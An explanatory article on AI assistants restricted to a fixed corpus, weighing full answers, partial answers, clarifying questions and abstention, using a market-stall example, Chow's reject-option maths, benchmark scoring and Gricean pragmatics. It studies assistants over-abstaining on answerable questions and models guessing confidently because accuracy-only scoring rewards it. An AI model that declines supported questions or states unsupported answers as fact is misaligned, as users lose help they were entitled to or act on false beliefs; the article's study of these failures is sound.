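# Full answers, partial answers and abstention in AI assistants limited to a fixed set of documents

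## What a document-limited assistant is and how it can reply

A document-limited assistant is a question-answering program that may use only one set of documents, called the corpus. The corpus might be a company's help pages, a hospital's leaflets or a government website. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's published guidance, is a large public example. The restriction is useful because a publisher vouches for the documents and readers can check an answer against the page it came from.

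Limiting an assistant to a fixed set of documents also leaves some questions without a complete answer. The assistant can then answer anyway, answer only the part its documents cover, ask the user a question, or decline. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) argues that a partial reply that admits its limits, or no answer at all, is better than misleading information. Whether that is true depends partly on what users believe after reading each kind of reply, and on what they do when they get no answer.

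### From a question to a written answer

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software searches the corpus for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the corpus into passages. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a set of test conversations for RAG systems, uses passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighbouring passages overlap by 100 tokens. Its 7,661 US government web pages became 49,607 passages. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at headings instead, which turned about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 pieces, according to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Where the software splits a page can change what a passage appears to mean. The GOV.UK page *Food business registration* has a rule about registering 28 days before trading,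 under the heading "England, Wales and Northern Ireland". Without that heading, the passage no longer shows that the rule doesn't cover Scotland.

When a question arrives, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it. Older methods count shared words. Semantic search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. A question about selling cakes at a fair can then lead to a page about food businesses. In a conversation, a model often rewrites the question before searching, for example changing "its address?" to "What is the address of Apple Inc?", because the original wording doesn't name the company.

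Katsis and colleagues gave the model only the top five passages from each search. With their best search method, those five included 52% of the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. The figure was 89% for the first question of a conversation and 47% for later ones.

The model then writes its reply from the question, the earlier conversation, the passages and an instruction. In *MTRAG*, the instruction was to reply in under 150 words, grounded in the documents, or to say "I do not have specific information" if they held no answer. Because the model sees only a handful of passages, it can establish that those passages lack an answer but not that the whole corpus does.

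The instruction also does not reliably stop the model from using what it learned in training. One *MTRAG* question asks how many films the Marvel character Doctor Strange appears in, and the passages mention an "untitled sequel" to *Avengers: Infinity War*. Llama 3.1 405B supplied the title, *Avengers: Endgame*, and GPT-4o added another film that the passages don't mention. Both additions were true, but they made the replies less grounded. Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support every claim in a reply.

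### One question, five replies

In an invented example, a user asks how to register a market stall selling home-made food and how long approval takes. The corpus is national guidance and includes three real pages: *Food business registration* and *Market stall licence*, both on GOV.UK, and the Food Standards Agency's *Getting ready to start your food business*. Together they cover the first half of the question well. The trader must register the food business with the local authority at least 28 days before trading. Registration is free, and the authority cannot refuse it. The stall needs a separate licence from the council.

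None of the three pages gives a processing time for that licence. Councils publish processing times on their websites, and these vary. St Helens Council's *Apply for street or market trading* gives up to six weeks for most decisions and up to two months for some. Hillingdon Council's *Street trading pitch licence* gives a target of 60 days, and Hinckley and Bosworth Borough Council's *How to apply for a street trading consent licence* gives three months as the normal period.

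The assistant could send any of these:

- Full answer: "Register your food business with your local council at least 28 days before you start trading, and apply to the council for a market stall licence. Approval takes 28 days."
- Partial answer: "Register your food business with your local council at least 28 days before you start trading. Registration is free and the council cannot refuse it. You also need a market stall licence from the council. I could not find how long councils take to decide on a licence, so ask yours before you book a pitch. See *Food business registration* and *Market stall licence*."
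- Clarifying question: "Which council area will the stall be in?"
- Abstention with a pointer: "I can't answer that from the guidance I have. These pages may help: *Food business registration*, *Market stall licence*."
- Bare abstention: "Sorry, I can't answer that question."

A full answer addresses every part of the question, but it can still be false. Here the last sentence is wrong because the 28 days are the trader's deadline for registering, not the council's processing time. No other figure in the passages looks like a processing time. A reader who follows the link to check will find "28 days" on the page. This is a misleading answer, meaning one that leaves the reader with a false belief.

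The partial answer has three parts: what the documents support, a statement of what is missing, and somewhere to go next. Without that statement, the reply can also mislead, because a user who asked about timing and reads only about 28 days may well assume that the figure answers the question. A guess with a warning attached ("I'm not sure, but probably about four weeks") is different from a partial answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, count such replies as "partial abstention", but the documents still don't support the guess.

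Good partial answers are also hard to write. For the Doctor Strange question, the model reply that the *MTRAG* annotators approved begins correctly by stating that it has no exact count, then lists the films it can name. But one of these, *The Amazing Spider-Man*, is a comic book in the source passage.

### Why a full answer may be unavailable

The processing time is missing because of a gap in the corpus. Answers can also be missing for other reasons, which call for different replies. The questions and faults in this table are invented variations on the stall example.

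| Cause | Market-stall version | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Subject outside scope | "Which market gets the most customers?" | Abstention with a pointer, plus a line on what the assistant covers |
| Gap in the corpus | "How do I register, and how long does approval take?" | Partial answer; abstention with a pointer if the corpus covers no part |
| Retrieval failure | The licence page exists, but the search misses it | A second search, then abstention with a pointer |
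| Ambiguous question | "Do I need a licence?" | Clarifying question |
| Personal facts missing | "Does the 28-day rule apply to me?" | Clarifying question, or an answer with its conditions |
| Personal advice wanted | "Should I wait for a permanent pitch?" | Partial answer: what each licence allows, with no recommendation |
| False premise | "How do I appeal if the council refuses my food registration?" | Correction, then whatever answer remains |
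| Conflicting pages | One page has 28 days, another has 14 | The newer rule, or both if the dates do not settle it |
| Out-of-date page | The only page on the subject predates a rule change | Answer with the page's date and a pointer to the responsible office |

A model that receives five passages without the answer cannot tell whether the documents lack it or the search missed it. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for diagnosing and repairing RAG systems, was tested on 30 short documents about ten fictional companies because telling these cases apart requires knowing in advance what the documents contain. Few people know that about a real website. It is therefore safer for an assistant to write "I could not find" than "the guidance does not cover", since the first is true in both cases.

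Asking the user helps only if the user has the missing information. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests on when models should decline, distinguishes between information missing from the question and information missing from the context. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) bases a rule on a similar distinction, in which the assistant asks when the user could supply the missing fact and abstains when nobody in the conversation can. The stall-holder can name a council, which would help the assistant suggest a better place to look, but cannot supply the council's processing time, so on that point a clarifying question only delays the assistant's admission that it doesn't know.

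In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) regard "I don't know" as the wrong reply to a question that is merely unclear. The assistant should instead ask for clarification, in a way that depends on how many meanings the question could have. If there are two or three, it gives a short answer for each and asks which one applies. If there are four to eight, it lists the options. If there are more, it just asks what the user meant. The models they tested did poorly on unclear questions, mostly because they picked one plausible reading and answered it.

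Official rules often raise a version of this problem because so many of them depend on facts about the person. In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) describe someone working for an employer in Canada who asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The duty lasts only for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the assistant has to ask how long the person has been away. In *ConditionalQA*, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) instead attach the conditions to the answer, for example that you can get a Funeral Expenses Payment if you are arranging a funeral in the UK. This saves a round of conversation but leaves the reader to check the conditions, which seems fine for one or two of them and less so for ten.

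Baidya's example falls between the two approaches. A user with fourteen months in a job asks about redundancy pay, and the system replies that yes, employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service. The reply states the rule and its condition correctly, but the "yes" wrongly suggests that this user qualifies. Without that word, it would be a decent conditional answer.

When a question contains a false premise, the assistant should correct it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, to which a good reply is that leopards don't have wings. The stall question also has a small false premise, because it assumes that the food registration needs approval, when only the licence does.

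When pages conflict, how an assistant should reply depends on why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted the search results for 458 queries by type of conflict. Where a source was out of date (62 queries), they want the reply to follow the newer one. Where sources held different opinions or reported different research findings (115 queries), they want a neutral summary of the views. They picked queries likely to produce conflict, so the counts don't show how often conflicts occur in general.

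All of this requires two pages that disagree, and a single outdated page gives the assistant no conflict to detect. *Food business registration* dates from August 2023, and the Food Standards Agency updated its page in September 2025. Both pages give the 28-day rule. If the rule had changed between those dates, an assistant with only the older page would have given the old deadline, which would have matched its document but been wrong.

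Researchers' marking schemes tend to obscure these differences. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) defines six kinds of request that a RAG system should not simply answer, and counts an outright refusal as acceptable for five of them. A system that replied "Sorry, I can't answer that" to every vague question would pass under this scheme but fail under the one used by Rosenthal and colleagues.

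### Abstention and safety refusal

Assistants also decline requests that they could answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusal, which is declining because an answer would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, which is declining because the model cannot answer reliably. Here, "abstention" means epistemic abstention. A document-limited assistant usually abstains because the passages do not support an answer.

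Wen and colleagues combine both in one formula. A question *x* and a draft reply *y* get three scores between 0 and 1: *a(x)* for how answerable the question is, *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in the reply, and *h* for how well the question and reply fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers normally if all are 1. For other values, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. The output does not show which score was 0, so someone who asks about licence times and someone who asks how to hide a dirty kitchen from an inspector can both get "I can't help with that".

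Much of the research on how people react when an assistant turns them down concerns safety refusals, which imply that something is wrong with the request. An abstention implies that something is missing from the documents, so the user's obvious next step is to look elsewhere. Users' annoyance at safety refusals is therefore weak evidence that abstentions would annoy them.

A scope limit, a rule on which subjects or kinds of request the assistant will handle, can make it even harder to tell a refusal of a harmful request from a reply that only reflects a gap in the documents. Peng and colleagues point out that a chatbot built on documents about Disney would probably turn away a question about committing a financial crime simply because the documents don't cover it. The user would see that reply as a refusal of a harmful request.

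### Answering without support, declining with support

A document-limited assistant can fail by giving an answer the corpus does not support, such as "Approval takes 28 days", or by declining to answer when the corpus does support an answer, which is called over-abstention. The bare abstention to the stall question is over-abstention because the corpus covers registration in detail and the user gets none of that information.

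An assistant can answer questions that its documents don't cover and also decline others that they do. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared several ways of searching one document, using 51 questions, five of which had no answer in it. A system using semantic search answered four of those five anyway and declined 11 questions that the document did answer. Poor search is a likely reason, since the semantic search failed to retrieve the relevant evidence for 13 of the 51 questions. A system that let a model run its own searches answered none of the five but declined eight answerable questions. A simple text search made neither mistake, though it gave other kinds of wrong answers. Five unanswerable questions are far too few to rank the systems.

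## When answering is worth the risk of being wrong

The Government Digital Service prefers no answer to a misleading one. That preference doesn't settle when an assistant should stay silent, because the assistant can at best estimate roughly how likely an answer is to be right. Most users would probably want an answer that is 99% likely to be right, even if they think a wrong answer is worse than none, but many wouldn't want one that is only 50% likely to be right. The probability below which silence is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and what users can do if they get no answer.

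### Chow's reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this point for machines that read printed characters. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both of the main papers. In the first, from 1957, Chow considered a machine that reads numerals on business documents and can reject a character instead of naming it. The designer assigns a loss to every outcome, and the machine picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Some mistakes can carry a greater loss than others. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in a sum of money is easy to spot.

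Chow's 1970 paper turns the costs of a correct reading, an error and a rejection into a single threshold. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and silence is worth 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Answering has a positive expected value only when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, then *c* = 4 and the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, an average of four in five answers are right, for a gain of 4, and one is wrong, for a loss of 4, so answering and staying silent have the same expected value. The threshold is 0.5 for *c* = 1 and 0.9 for *c* = 9.

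A ranking of outcomes alone therefore doesn't determine the threshold. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive value of *c* fits that ranking, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Following the rule also means withholding some correct answers. One of Chow's examples has two kinds of pattern whose measurements form overlapping bell curves. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a machine that must always choose gets 159 patterns in 1,000 wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, Chow's formulas give 45 errors and 334 rejections. The rejections prevent 114 errors but discard 220 correct readings, which is still worthwhile if an error does four times as much harm as a correct reading does good. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the errors to 18 but adds another 187 rejections, or about seven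 for each error avoided. The best policy therefore includes some over-abstention, and a list of questions that an assistant could have answered correctly doesn't prove that its threshold is too high.

### What silence is worth

Chow's rejected characters went to a second scan or to a person. Users who get no answer also do something next, and the value of silence, *s*, depends on what that is. Answering is better than silence when *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *s*, so the threshold becomes

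(*s* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

This is Chow's 1970 formula in different units. If a helpline is open, abstaining might be worth 0.3, because the user loses some time but probably gets a good answer there. With *c* = 4, the threshold is then 0.86. If the user has a deadline and no other source, abstaining might be worth −0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.70.

Suppose that a user who gets no answer turns to another source, which is right with probability *r*, and believes it as readily as the assistant. Silence is then worth *r* − (1 − *r*) × *c*. When this is put into the formula, *c* cancels out and the threshold is *r*, so the assistant should answer if it is more likely to be right than that other source. A friend who is right 70% of the time gives *s* = −0.5, the same value as in the deadline case. A helpline that is right 95% of the time gives the 0.3 above if the wait lowers the value of silence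 by 0.45.

A deadline can also make a wrong answer more harmful, because it leaves no time to correct the mistake. If the deadline raises *c* from 4 to 9 while *s* stays at −0.5, the threshold is 0.85, almost what it was with the helpline open. Urgency by itself is therefore a weak argument for answering.

*s* can also vary from question to question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own cost of rejection. An assistant could fairly easily take a helpline's opening hours into account, but it would have to ask the user about a deadline. An abstention that names the right office is worth more than "Sorry, I can't answer that question", and the more useful the referral, the more confident the assistant should be before it answers instead.

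### Adding the partial answer

Chow's machine could only name a character or reject it. An assistant can also answer the part of a question that its documents cover. Let that part be worth *v* if it is right, and let *q* be the probability that it is. Some readers will miss the statement that something is missing and take the reply as complete. Call the probability of that *m* and its cost *d*. The partial answer is then worth

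*q* × *v* − (1 − *q*) × *c* − *m* × *d*

In an illustrative case, *v* = 0.6, *q* = 0.97, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, a helpline is open (*s* = 0.3), and a full answer is 85% likely to be right.

| Reply | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 | 0.25 |
| Abstention | *s* | 0.30 |
| Partial answer, *m* = 0.1 | 0.582 − 0.12 − 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Partial answer, *m* = 0.3 | 0.582 − 0.12 − 0.3 | 0.16 |

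The partial answer is the best of the three replies if one reader in ten takes it as complete, but the worst if three in ten do. It falls below abstention when the share of readers who make this mistake (*m*) passes about 0.16, and below the full answer at about 0.21. The same wording might produce either result, depending on how readers understand it.

The value of *d* matters just as much. Setting it at 1 assumes that taking a partial answer as complete does a quarter of the harm of a wrong answer. That seems reasonable for a reader who merely stops looking too early. But in the market-stall example, a reader who takes the 28 days for the council's processing time ends up with the same false belief as a reader of the wrong full answer, so *d* should be 4. If every mistaken reader is like that, a partial answer with *m* = 0.1 is worth only 0.06, and it would beat abstention only if fewer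 than about 4% of readers made the mistake.

The ranking is also sensitive to the other numbers. If the full answer were 88% likely to be right instead of 85%, it would be worth 0.40 and beat even the better partial answer. Few systems can distinguish an 85% chance of being right from an 88% chance. *v* and *s* also aren't really independent. A user can read half the answer and phone a helpline about the rest, but if no helpline is open, half an answer might be nearly useless, for example to a trader who must decide today whether to pay for a pitch. So the calculation is useful mainly for identifying what has to be measured, and it can't show that partial answers are best in general.

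### How scoring changes the ranking

The same penalties apply when a publisher compares whole systems. Suppose System A answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 72 right, while System B answers 72 of them and gets 68 right. A has the higher plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 72% to B's 68%. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* = 4 points and an abstention scores 0, A scores 72 − 28 × 4 = −40, which is worse than never answering, and B scores 68 − 4 × 4 = 52.

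If the two systems give the same replies to the 72 questions that both answer, then 4 of A's 28 extra answers are right and 24 are wrong. A scores higher than B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a sixth of the credit for a right one. Changing the value of silence makes little difference here. Even at *s* = −0.5, B scores 38.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives real results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The table compares these models with the two invented systems. The answer rate is the share of questions a system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

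| System | Plain accuracy | Answer rate | Selective accuracy | Score per 100 questions, *c* = 1 | Score per 100 questions, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 100% | 72% | 44 | −40 |
| B | 68% | 72% | 94% | 64 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 99% | 24% | −51 | −276 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 48% | 46% | −4 | −82 |

The older model has higher plain accuracy than the newer one but much lower scores on both measures that penalize wrong answers. Under a penalty, even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

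Selective accuracy can't replace plain accuracy as the single measure, because a system could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99. The answer rate is even easier to raise, since a system only has to answer everything. To decide which system is better, a publisher needs both figures and a penalty for errors.

### Whether test scores teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy-only scoring is one reason why models state falsehoods so confidently. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets *c* = 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of a point, compared with no chance for admitting ignorance. The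 paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score it below an answer with minor falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding tests for made-up answers would help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose stating a threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is 3 points for *t* = 0.75. This reverses Chow's rule by choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it.

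The argument also applies to systems that search documents before answering. When the search finds nothing clear, accuracy-only scoring still rewards a guess. A publisher who judges an assistant by how many questions it answers correctly creates the same incentive, even if the instructions tell the assistant to decline when unsure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at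 accuracy would have dropped the safeguard for all four. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty, including zero.

The proof and the experiment concern incentives and don't show how much of models' guessing comes from test scores. There are other plausible causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about tests but also attributes guessing to training on human ratings. It describes this training as rewarding confident replies whether or not they are correct, and better tests would not remove that incentive.

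Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

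Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording, using 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so a failure to estimate their own confidence can't fully explain the result. This suggests that an instruction such as "say so if you don't know" may greatly change how often a document-limited assistant declines without making it decline the right questions.

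One defence of the proposal is that these models learned under the old scoring, and the new scoring is meant to change how developers train them. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, but it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. However, a single small model is weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and that grading every reply as correct, wrong or "I don't know" is a simplification. These three grades leave a serious gap for a document-limited assistant, because none of them covers answering half a question and admitting that the other half is missing. Tuning a model to them would do little to teach it to give such partial answers.

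### When the numbers are unknown

Chow's rule needs a probability that an answer is right, and a model's own estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an assistant gives each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right, but only 70% are. With *c* = 4, the estimate predicts an average gain of 0.5 per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a similar scoring rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its estimated chance of success is accurate.

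This was a large problem in the tests by Wang and colleagues. When they applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer, every model's score improved on a set of very hard questions. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where not answering scores 0. But all ten models still scored below zero because they were too confident. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 0.91, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.84.

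A developer can correct for overconfidence by checking a model's confidence against questions with known answers, but the correction may not carry over to other questions. Moon fitted a correction on trivia questions and applied it to different factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the corrected system scored worse than one with only the "I abstain" line added. An assistant adjusted on test questions written by staff could have the same problem with questions from the public.

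*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and separate thresholds for different classes work better. By analogy, an assistant that is more overconfident about tax than about bank holidays could have a stricter threshold for tax.

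Small errors in confidence do little damage, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a system only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability falls on. A wrong choice close to the threshold loses little, since the expected loss is (1 + *c*) times the distance from it. With *c* = 4 and a threshold of 0.86, answering at 0.85 instead of abstaining loses only 0.05. The largest losses come from answers that seem nearly certain but are often wrong.

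The penalty for a wrong answer also differs between users. Suppose half the people asking a question are just curious (*c* = 1), and the other half will sign a contract based on the answer (*c* = 9). If silence is worth 0, an answer that is 85% likely to be right is worth 0.70 to the first group and −0.50 to the second. An assistant that uses the average penalty of 5 has a threshold of 0.83, so it answers everyone, for an average gain of 0.10 despite the expected loss to those who will sign. If it could tell the groups apart and answer only the curious, the average gain across all users would be 0.35.

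Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An alternative is to limit the share of cases that a system may reject, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops for situations where nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is. A publisher might decide, for example, that the assistant can decline at most 20% of questions. This avoids estimating harm, but if the corpus doesn't cover 40% of the questions, the assistant must answer at least half of those without support.

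Unnoticed errors make it even harder to decide how heavily to weigh errors against rejections. Chow observed in 1970 that rejections are easy to count because the machine records each one, while finding errors usually takes human inspection. He also showed how to calculate the error rate from the way the number of rejections changes with the threshold. But this works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate, and a language model's may not be.

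A publisher that relies on complaints will therefore see nearly all of the abstentions but only some of the errors. Suppose that users of systems A and B report one wrong answer in seven. A's 28 errors produce four reports, so it appears to have given 96 good answers and 4 bad ones, which scores 80 with *c* = 4. B's four errors may produce no reports, but it still appears to score only 72, because its 28 abstentions are all visible. A looks better on complaints alone, although its true score is −40 and B's is 52. Someone has to check a sample of the answers that nobody complained about to discover this.

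## When a partial answer informs and when it misleads

A reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A partial answer does more harm than no answer if enough readers take it as complete. Even careful readers may do so, because they interpret the reply the way people normally interpret each other.

### What readers infer from an omission

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with four maxims. Speakers should be truthful (quality), as informative as the conversation requires but no more so (quantity), relevant (relation), and clear and brief (manner). The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* likens the maxims to contractual obligations, since breaking one doesn't prove it false. Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out.

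In an example from eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo replies, "He fed the cat." Aya concludes that Raj didn't clean the litterbox, although Bo never said so.

Westera (2013), in *Exhaustivity through the maxim of Relation*, breaks this kind of inference into three steps. Here they are for a trader who asks what a food stall needs and gets a reply that mentions only food registration:

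1. If I also needed a licence, the assistant would have told me.
2. It didn't, so it has no information that I need one.
3. So I don't need one.

Linguists disagree about the last step. Chierchia and colleagues, whom Westera quotes, hold that it doesn't follow from Grice's maxims and logic alone, while Westera argues that it does. In practice, the step is safe only if the speaker knows the subject well. A friend who has run a stall for years would know about the licence, but an assistant that has seen five passages may not. The trader can't see those passages, and a government's name on the page is a good reason to assume that the assistant knows the rules. Readers are therefore especially likely to take the last step with an official assistant, even when its search has missed the relevant page.

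Writing about early database programs in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), Kaplan argued that if a program converses in ordinary language, its users will assume that it follows the ordinary conventions of conversation. This is presumably even more true of language models, which write far more fluently.

According to van Elswyk's *Deceiving without answering*, the standard view in philosophy is that a liar says something she doesn't believe, while a speaker who merely misleads conveys it without saying it. In an example from the lecture *The pragmatics of questions and answers*, A has lost a wallet and asks whether B knows where it is. B, who has it in his pocket, replies that he saw it on the kitchen table earlier. That may well be true, but A will probably take it to mean "No, but I saw it on the kitchen table", because someone who knew where the wallet was would have said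 so. A reader who reasons the same way about an assistant's partial answer can be misled too, even if the assistant isn't trying to hide anything.

### Partial and complete answers

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, describe precisely how much a reply settles. They start with every way the world might be, as far as the questioner knows. A question divides these possibilities into groups that don't overlap, one for each complete answer. A yes-or-no question makes two groups. A question about which of three people did something makes eight, because each person either did it or didn't. A complete answer leaves only one group, while a partial answer rules out at least one but leaves more than one.

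Suppose a trader asks whether a stall needs a food registration, a stall licence or both. The correct answer is both, but the assistant replies, "You must register your food business."

| Possible answer | After the words of the reply | After the reader's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Registration only | Still possible | The only one left |
| Licence only | Ruled out | Ruled out |
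| Neither | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Taken literally, the reply leaves two possibilities, one of which is true. It is therefore a true partial answer, since Groenendijk and Stokhof require only that the true answer remain among those left. The trader's inference then rules out the true possibility, leaving a false answer that looks complete. Adding "I could not find whether you need a licence" gives no information about stalls, but it keeps the first row as a possibility.

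Whether a reply fully answers a question also depends on what the questioner already believes. "Your council has the same target as Hillingdon" is a complete answer to a question about that target only for a trader who knows that Hillingdon's is 60 days. A false belief can turn a true statement into a false answer. In one of Groenendijk and Stokhof's examples, someone wrongly believes that if one thing is true, another must be true as well. When this person learns that the first is true, they get a false answer about the second. A trader who assumes that any period on a page about registration is the council's processing time will make this mistake with "28 days before you start trading". Checking each sentence against its source can't catch the error, because it comes from the trader's assumption.

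### Lessons from early databases

An assistant can often infer a user's beliefs from the question. Kaplan built a database program, CO-OP, around this idea. One of his examples is the question "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?" If no department sells knives, "None" is correct. But someone who knew that would have no reason to ask, so the question shows that the user thinks some departments do sell knives. "None" leaves that belief in place and even seems to confirm it. The better reply is that no departments sell knives.

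Kaplan called correct but unhelpful replies of the first kind "stonewalling". In his example, a user asks which students failed a course, whether anyone failed it and how many passed. The answers are "Nil", "No" and "Zero". The user has to ask a fourth question, whether the course took place at all, to learn that it didn't.

CO-OP avoided this by testing the parts of a question. The question "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" links students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the full search found nothing, the program could run up to nine smaller searches on connected parts of the question, such as Linguistics courses or students with Fs. If there were no Linguistics courses, it replied "I don't know of any Linguistics courses" instead of "None".

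*An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) surveys this work and the research that followed it. It takes from Grice the standard that an answer should be correct, useful and not misleading. Aravind Joshi had extended Grice's maxim of quality to say that a speaker should also avoid true statements that imply something false. In one example, a user who probably believes that most associate professors have tenure asks whether Sam is an associate professor. The recommended reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure," because a bare "Yes" would leave the user believing that he does. For the same reason, an assistant should mention the stall licence even to a trader who asks only about food registration.

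The survey also describes alternatives to answering only "none". A program can find the smallest part of the question that fails, which saves the user from asking more questions that must also fail. It can then drop that part and return whatever matches the rest. For example, if no employee owns a red car, the program might list those who own cars of other colours.

A document-limited assistant can use both techniques, but it can't assume that something doesn't exist because its documents don't mention it. Many of these databases made that assumption, treating a statement as false if it couldn't be proved. That is reasonable for a university's list of its own courses, since a course that isn't on the list presumably didn't run. Guidance pages aren't complete in this way, so if they give no processing time for a stall licence, councils may still have one.

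### What an honest partial answer contains

An honest partial answer should therefore include the supported part, the named gap and the pointer, and also indicate whether the guidance lacks the missing information or the search just failed to find it. The table shows all four parts for the trader who asked how to register a stall and how long approval takes.

| Part | Good version | Bad version |
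|---|---|---|
| Supported part | "Register your food business at least 28 days before you start trading." | "Allow 28 days." |
| Named gap | "I could not find how long councils take to decide on a stall licence." | "This information may be incomplete." |
| Location of the gap | "The pages I found do not give a time." | "There is no set time." |
| Pointer | "Your council's street trading page may give its processing time." | "See *Food business registration*." |

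A partial answer has to include enough context that nobody can mistake the part the documents support for the part that is missing. For example, "Allow 28 days" is sound advice about registration, but a reader who asked about approval will think approval takes 28 days.

Naming the gap stops the reader's inference at its first step, because the reader can no longer assume that the assistant would have mentioned a processing time. A general disclaimer does this badly because it applies equally to every part of the reply, so the reader cannot tell that the registration rule is well supported and the processing time is absent. Naming the gap also distinguishes a partial answer from "partial compliance" in user studies, where an assistant deliberately withholds details and may not say so.

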